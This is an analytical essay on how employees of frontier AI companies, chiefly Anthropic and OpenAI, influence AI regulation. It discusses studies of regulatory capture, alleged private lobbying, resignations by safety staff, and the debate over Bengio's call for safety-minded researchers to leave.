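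Defenders of the profit argument could reply that Anthropic sells a reputation for safety, so even positions that cost it money are profitable overall. But if any position can count as profitable, the argument can't be used to predict anything. Nor does it then imply that staff are powerless, because they can change which positions are profitable. OpenAI's researchers made their president's political donations riskier for the company by hinting that colleagues might leave. Internal governance staff can show that a safety duty costs less than executives feared.

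A more modest version of the argument still holds. Commercial pressure limits which changes staff can win, so they should succeed more often with rules that cost little to follow than with rules that could stop a product. This roughly matches the record of Anthropic, which endorsed publishing safety frameworks but resisted letting officials block a model without going to court.

The claim that companies talk about danger only to win favourable regulation is weaker. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But an executive who fears AI may still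 fight a particular law, especially if he believes his own company should stay ahead.

### Research on industry influence

Researchers have mostly studied how the industry as a whole influences policy, not what individual employees achieve. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily.

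| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over university research | 10 |
| Information management: control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
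| Media capture | 7 |

These counts measure how often experts thought of a channel, not how well it works, and the sample is only 17 people. Still, agenda-setting ranks above lobbying, and policy researchers and internal governance staff can do it without meeting a legislator. The safety frameworks that California and New York wrote into law are an example. They made binding rules easier to pass, but as a result those laws mostly required companies to follow their own plans.

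Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, mapped the industry's methods of influencing regulation more broadly. The most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They also describe former policymakers who go on to advise or work for AI companies. These hires give a developer contacts and knowledge of procedure, but we can't tell from a former official's job history which way she pushes her new employer.

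Companies can use safety work to argue against regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Yew and Judge (2025) as showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. In its 2022 white paper, OpenAI cited its own safeguards to support an exemption from the EU's high-risk duties. The staff who built those safeguards may have wanted only to make the product safer, and would have had little say over how a lobbyist later used their work.

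Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. American agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and often on broader questions. The researchers collected comments from 40 such consultations on AI by 10 federal agencies. They discarded very short submissions and mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test set, the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations people had marked by hand.

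Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited laws and other legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave the formal legal case to their associations. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. 38 commenters of various kinds accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

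These results count against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with research, at least through public comments. They do not show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues mention earlier studies in which businesses had disproportionate effects on final rules, and companies can also lobby in person and testify to Congress. The business category covers all kinds of companies, so it may not describe frontier developers well. The findings are mildly discouraging for policy researchers at a developer whose job is to bring evidence to governments, because companies' public comments contain surprisingly little of it.

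### What companies ask for in private

Several people on AI safety forums believe that the companies, including Anthropic, oppose regulation more strongly in private than in public. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* lists the companies' positions from public records, and its author has the impression that they are "even more anti-regulation in private than in public". Another forum user reported hearing the same from a few people in Washington and Brussels, but said they had refused to be quoted.

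In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin writes that Anthropic's Jack Clark talks about alignment in public, but tells officials much the same as OpenAI's lobbyists do about the danger of smarter-than-human AI. He invites readers to ask the officials, but gives no other evidence. He also says that Anthropic lobbied against making safety frameworks mandatory. This is too simple, because Dempsey accepted a legal duty to publish such a framework in the 2024 letter.

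The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken or kill strong rules in the EU, California and New York. Public letters and statements partly support this for SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, although Amodei's letter to Newsom was mildly favourable to the amended SB 1047. Less public evidence supports the claim about Europe. Anthropic's defenders in these discussions mostly argued that it would push for better policies than any other developer, which could be true even if many of the criticisms are fair.

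One critic thought that Anthropic's safety researchers trusted the policy team too readily because they were not policy experts themselves. If so, Anthropic loses a source of internal pressure, since technical staff are the employees it would find hardest to replace. Wiblin argues that employees outside the policy team had little chance to object to the draft bill until someone leaked it, because Anthropic had circulated it privately.

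Only a few cases of private lobbying are well documented, and they do not show a consistent difference between companies' private and public positions. In its white paper, OpenAI asked for less regulation than Altman later proposed in public, and Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its published framework. But in 2025 Anthropic's lobbyists were working against the moratorium on state AI laws before Amodei publicly opposed it, so in that case the company's private position was more favourable to regulation.

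Disclosure rules partly explain the lack of evidence. European citizens can request many of the Commission's records of meetings, whereas the American freedom of information law does not cover Congress. Companies may generally be more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but nobody has published enough records to establish this.

### Staff who left

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He later founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Even candid insiders can face the constraint he described. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining the company. He stressed that he spoke only for himself, but he shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

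After leaving OpenAI, Brundage could publicly criticise its letter to Newsom, and his institute could comment on bills such as the FRONTIER Act without a company's approval. OpenAI first endorsed mandatory audits in a state bill in May 2026, about 19 months after he left. He may have influenced that decision without holding a post there, through colleagues he once advised or through public argument, or he may have had no effect on it.

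Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements after the press reported on them. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop and published the scenario "AI 2027". Such forecasts can help set the political agenda by changing what politicians worry about, but their influence on a clause in a law is much harder to trace than that of Dempsey's letter.

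Jacob Coxon's departure had the most visible effects. Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and had no policy role, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Obsolete reported that his post had over 100 million views on X within a day. Earlier leavers had said similar things, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

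Within days, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, reported that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Coxon probably affected the timing of these statements. He is less likely to have changed the executives' minds in four days, particularly because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed staff in July.

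That month, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had also made a similar request without resigning. Their open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked governments only to prepare the tools, so the companies could endorse it without slowing anything down. But Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the letter's language and went further, so the employees who stayed may have influenced him at least as much as Coxon did.

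Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the testing nonprofit. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, and prove to independent assessors that they meet minimum standards. If binding rules eventually require such assessments, assessors outside the companies will need people with his experience.

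### Bengio's advice to leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, advised others to do the same. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he conceded that employees had real reasons to stay, including far better access to information and resources than the public has. But he thought that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were now asking them to.

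These researchers could go to Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That makes his advice practical, though it also gives him an interest in their decision. But LawZero is pursuing a technical solution, so for someone who thinks no such solution will arrive in time, moving there would be no better than doing alignment research at a developer.

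The fullest case against this kind of advice is Scott Alexander's "Against SURA", published in November. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded employees and companies should stop regardless of what their competitors do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. If the race continues, he wants the leading companies to be full of people who take alignment seriously, and he argues that a campaign to make those people quit would leave the companies with less careful staff.

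Mowshowitz replied that resignations clearly raise awareness, and that a moderate version of the campaign would probably help even if the race went on. He agreed that actions that make a pause more likely can also make a continued race more dangerous, but thought this was often untrue of the actions Alexander had in mind. The programmer Vitalik Buterin objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback plan was effectively the same as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI first.

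Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander thought a very good version of his fallback plan had at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, Alexander's main reason for keeping alignment researchers inside the companies mostly disappears.

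That reason was never the main one for policy staff, whose work is supposed to matter even if alignment fails. Their case for staying depends on whether they can get a developer to support rules that would stop it from building something dangerous. A policy employee at Anthropic could test this soon by asking the company to back the SAFE AI Act's provision letting the commerce secretary halt models. If she could not raise the question with the people who decide, Bengio's advice would apply more strongly to her than to the researchers he was addressing, because her access would give her nothing she could not have outside the company.
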